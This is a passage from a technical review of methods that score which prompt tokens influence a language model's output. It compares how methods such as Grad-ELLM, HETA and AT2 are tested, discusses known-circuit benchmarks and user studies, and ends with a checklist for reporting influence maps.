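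After the correction, random scores came last on the retention test in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On the removal test, they still beat three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need the surrounding words to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order.

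The correction is more convincing than the ranking of methods the paper derives from it. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average on the removal test in both models. In one model, this average depends heavily on the BoolQ dataset, where Grad-ELLM scored three times as high as on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, it would be fourth, behind value zeroing, raw attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they used to compare the methods.

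### Scores from gradients

A backward pass, which runs through the model from the output to the input, gives the gradients for all tokens at once. Liu and colleagues use it to calculate

influence = ‖vᵀJ‖

where J measures how the model's final vector changes when a token's input vector changes slightly, and v is a direction in that final vector. Semantic Scope uses the direction that determines one output token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole probability distribution the most, and Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself, which affects how confident the prediction is.

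Liu and colleagues tested these methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. With zeros as the replacement, the best Scope beat the best established method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, lost in one, and was inconclusive in the other. The evidence for an improvement is good, but the improvement is small, at 0.03 to 0.16 on scores of about 0.8 to 1.9. The comparison also includes only two established methods, both gradient-based, and picking the best of three Scopes on the same passages gives the Scopes a slight advantage.

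Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well although neither depends on which word the test was scoring. For a prompt such as "The French speak", they would give the same map whether the target was "French" or "Dutch". A method can therefore score well on a test with one target per prompt by finding words that matter to the prediction in general, so a good score is little evidence that its map explains why the model preferred one answer to another. Recording the logit difference between two answers, for several pairs on each prompt, would test that.

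Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would affect the output. For instance, x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0, but moving x to 1 changes its value by 1. For each token, HETA therefore takes a weighted sum of two quantities: an estimate of how quickly the gradient changes, and the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. It then multiplies this sum by a version of attention rollout that accounts for vector length.

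HETA came first in every comparison with nine other methods, often by a wide margin. On one dataset with GPT-J, its Soft-NC was 10.3 and the next best was 2.05. But these tests used Soft-NC and Soft-NS without controlling how much text remains, so the margin may partly reflect how many words each method removed. Some of the reported Soft-NC values are negative, which is impossible under the formula Huang and Chan give, so the two papers' numbers aren't comparable.

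Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 texts, each a story extract followed by a science passage that contains the answer to a question. A method scores well if it puts more weight on the science passage than on the story. By their description, the weights add up to 1 and HETA's are never negative, so its score can't exceed 1. But they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10, so the description is incomplete. The science passage also always comes second, so a map that simply gives more weight to recent tokens would do well.

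### Scores from ablation and learned attention

Ablation directly measures the effect of removing words, but it requires running the model many times. ContextCite, a 2024 method, removes random sets of sentences from a prompt and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model to these results and scores each sentence by its coefficient, which estimates how much the sentence contributes to that probability. Each new prompt requires fitting a new linear model.

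Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose AT2, which learns from ablations once and then needs only attention weights. A source's score is

score = Σ θₕ × (attention weight from head h)

with one coefficient θₕ for every head in the model. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which costs about as much as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Compared with a method that needs 32 passes per prompt, AT2 pays for itself after about 2,000 prompts.

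On several datasets for question answering, summarisation and reasoning, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model with many ablations. It consistently beat gradients and a plain average of the attention weights, which did especially badly in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The coefficients also worked well on tasks they hadn't been fitted to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard unimportant passages before the model answered a question, and the answers improved.

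This is good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to estimate which words matter, if one knows which heads to trust. It doesn't show that those heads carry the influence, because a head may get a large coefficient by attending to the same words as other heads that do.

The table compares the costs. The times in seconds are Huang and Chan's averages for one film review on Llama 3.1 8B.

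| Method | What it uses | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention weights in the last layer | 0.31 seconds |
| Grad-ELLM | Query-key scores, value vectors and gradients | 0.32 seconds |
| Saliency | Size of the gradient | 0.63 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at 16 points between a blank input and the real one | 6.45 seconds |
| ReAgent | Replacing words with suggestions from another model | 17.5 seconds |
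| Value Zeroing | Zeroing one token's representation at a time | 45.2 seconds |
| Jacobian Scopes | Gradient of a chosen property of the output | One backward pass |
| ContextCite | Removing random sets of sentences | 32 or more forward passes |
| AT2 | Attention weights with learned coefficients | Under half a forward pass, after training |
| HETA | Rollout, curvature and masking | One masked forward pass per token, plus the curvature estimates |

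### Why papers rank methods differently

The ranking of methods can reverse from one task to another, even within one paper. Huang and Chan also ran deletion tests, recording how often the predicted label changed, so a larger area is better here. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews and on BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

| Ranking method | IMDb | BoolQ |
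|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| Saliency | 0.168 | 0.296 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 |

On film reviews, raw attention did well and saliency did slightly worse than chance. On BoolQ, saliency was clearly better, and attention was hardly better than chance. Mistral showed much the same pattern. Averaging over both datasets would hide this reversal, and testing on only one would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing on only the other.

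Papers also use the name "attention" for different scores. Huang and Chan take it from the last layer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues average it over all layers and heads, and Pramanik and colleagues test rollout. A poor result for one of these scores is weak evidence against the others.

A method's results also depend on the unit of text being tested. Fitting a linear model to ablations, as ContextCite does, comes close to the ideal in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, which measure how removing words or whole sentences affects a response. ContextCite does badly in Pramanik and colleagues' tests, which score single tokens. Pramanik and colleagues say that ContextCite works at the level of sentences, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

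ReAgent is usually among the better methods in the HETA comparison but near the bottom in Huang and Chan's retention test. The correction for retained text may explain part of this difference. Huang and Chan also ran ReAgent with faster settings, which could have made it perform worse.

Tests also differ in whether the model recalculates its attention after words are removed or keeps the original attention weights. Recalculating includes changes in where heads attend, while keeping the weights mostly measures the loss of the words' content. Huang and Chan tried both and found that different methods did best. In practice, the best choice is a method that did well on a similar task, with the same unit of text and a similar model.

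### Tests against known answers

All of these tests remove words, which can itself disturb the model. Researchers can avoid this by building a model whose workings they know in advance. They can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, or train a model to follow a chosen circuit. Suppose the circuit contains 10 of the model's 1,000 edges. If eight of the ten thickest lines a method draws belong to the circuit, its precision is 80%, compared with an average of 1% for lines chosen at random.

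The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes a model with a known circuit. For ordinary language models, it measures how well the components a method selects reproduce the full model's behaviour.

Failure on a built model is a strong reason to distrust a method, because these models are the easy case. Success is weaker evidence, because a compiled program usually has one route for each step and keeps different kinds of information apart. An ordinary model may spread a step over many heads, use several routes at once and compensate when one fails. A method that finds every edge in a compiled model could therefore still miss most of the edges in an ordinary one.

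The circuits found in ordinary models, such as the one for the prompt about Mary and John, are more realistic test cases. But researchers found them by patching, so a map that matches one shows only that the two methods agree, and both could miss the same backup head. A compromise is to train an ordinary model to depend on a rare word, for example to answer "unknown" whenever the prompt contains "tangerine". Researchers would not know which route the word's influence takes through the model, but a map that gives "tangerine" a low score would clearly be wrong.

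### Whether people draw correct conclusions

A visualisation can look convincing without any connection to the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the IT company Infosys, proposes a way to visualise how much each word in a prompt contributes to a model's predictions. It represents each word by a fixed vector from GloVe, a 2014 method that learns vectors from which words occur together, then adds up the vectors and measures how the sum changes when each word is removed. In the paper's example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the word "AI" gets a score of 10.60, "processes" gets 6.94 and "The" gets 0.0018.

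These scores look sensible, but the calculation never runs the language model. It gives the same map for every model, including two that answer the prompt differently, so it can't explain either answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the map is plausible, but there is no reason to think it is faithful. Such cases are easy to catch by running a method on two models that give different answers and checking whether the maps differ.

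Testing whether a map helps people predict the model's answers would be better than asking them whether it looks right, which would not expose this problem. Participants would see a prompt, the model's answer and a map, then predict the answer after one word of the prompt is changed. One control group would get no map, and another would get a map from a different method or with shuffled scores. The second group is needed because any map might make people read the prompt more carefully. If only the maps being tested improve predictions, people have learned something true about the model from them.

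Developers of attention tools have mostly evaluated their tools with expert interviews or their own examples, which don't measure whether users' predictions become more accurate. Huang and Chan's evaluation has no human participants, and they note that it is hard to say whether dense or sparse maps are easier to interpret without large user studies.

The study of Transformer Explainer is larger, but it tested how well the tool teaches. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned non-experts to the tool, a blog post or a video, and 90 of them passed the checks for attention and effort. They then took a seven-question quiz on how transformers work, including what queries, keys and values do. Users of the tool answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group. The quiz didn't ask anyone to predict GPT-2's output or explain a particular answer, so the result doesn't show whether the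 tool's attention display is faithful.

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but scored lower on the quiz. Users' confidence that they understand an influence map is therefore also poor evidence that they do.

### What a published influence map should report

- What a line measures, and which output or pair of outputs it concerns.
- The exact model, the layers and heads included, and how the method combines them.
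- What the drawing leaves out, including attention sinks, weak edges and any rescaling afterwards.
- How the authors chose the prompt, and how many other prompts they tried.
- The results of deletion and retention tests on each dataset, with the replacement for removed words, the amount of text that remained, and at least one alternative replacement.
- The same results for random scores and for a ranking based only on position.
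- Which edges the authors tested by intervention, with control edges and the cases in which the prediction failed.
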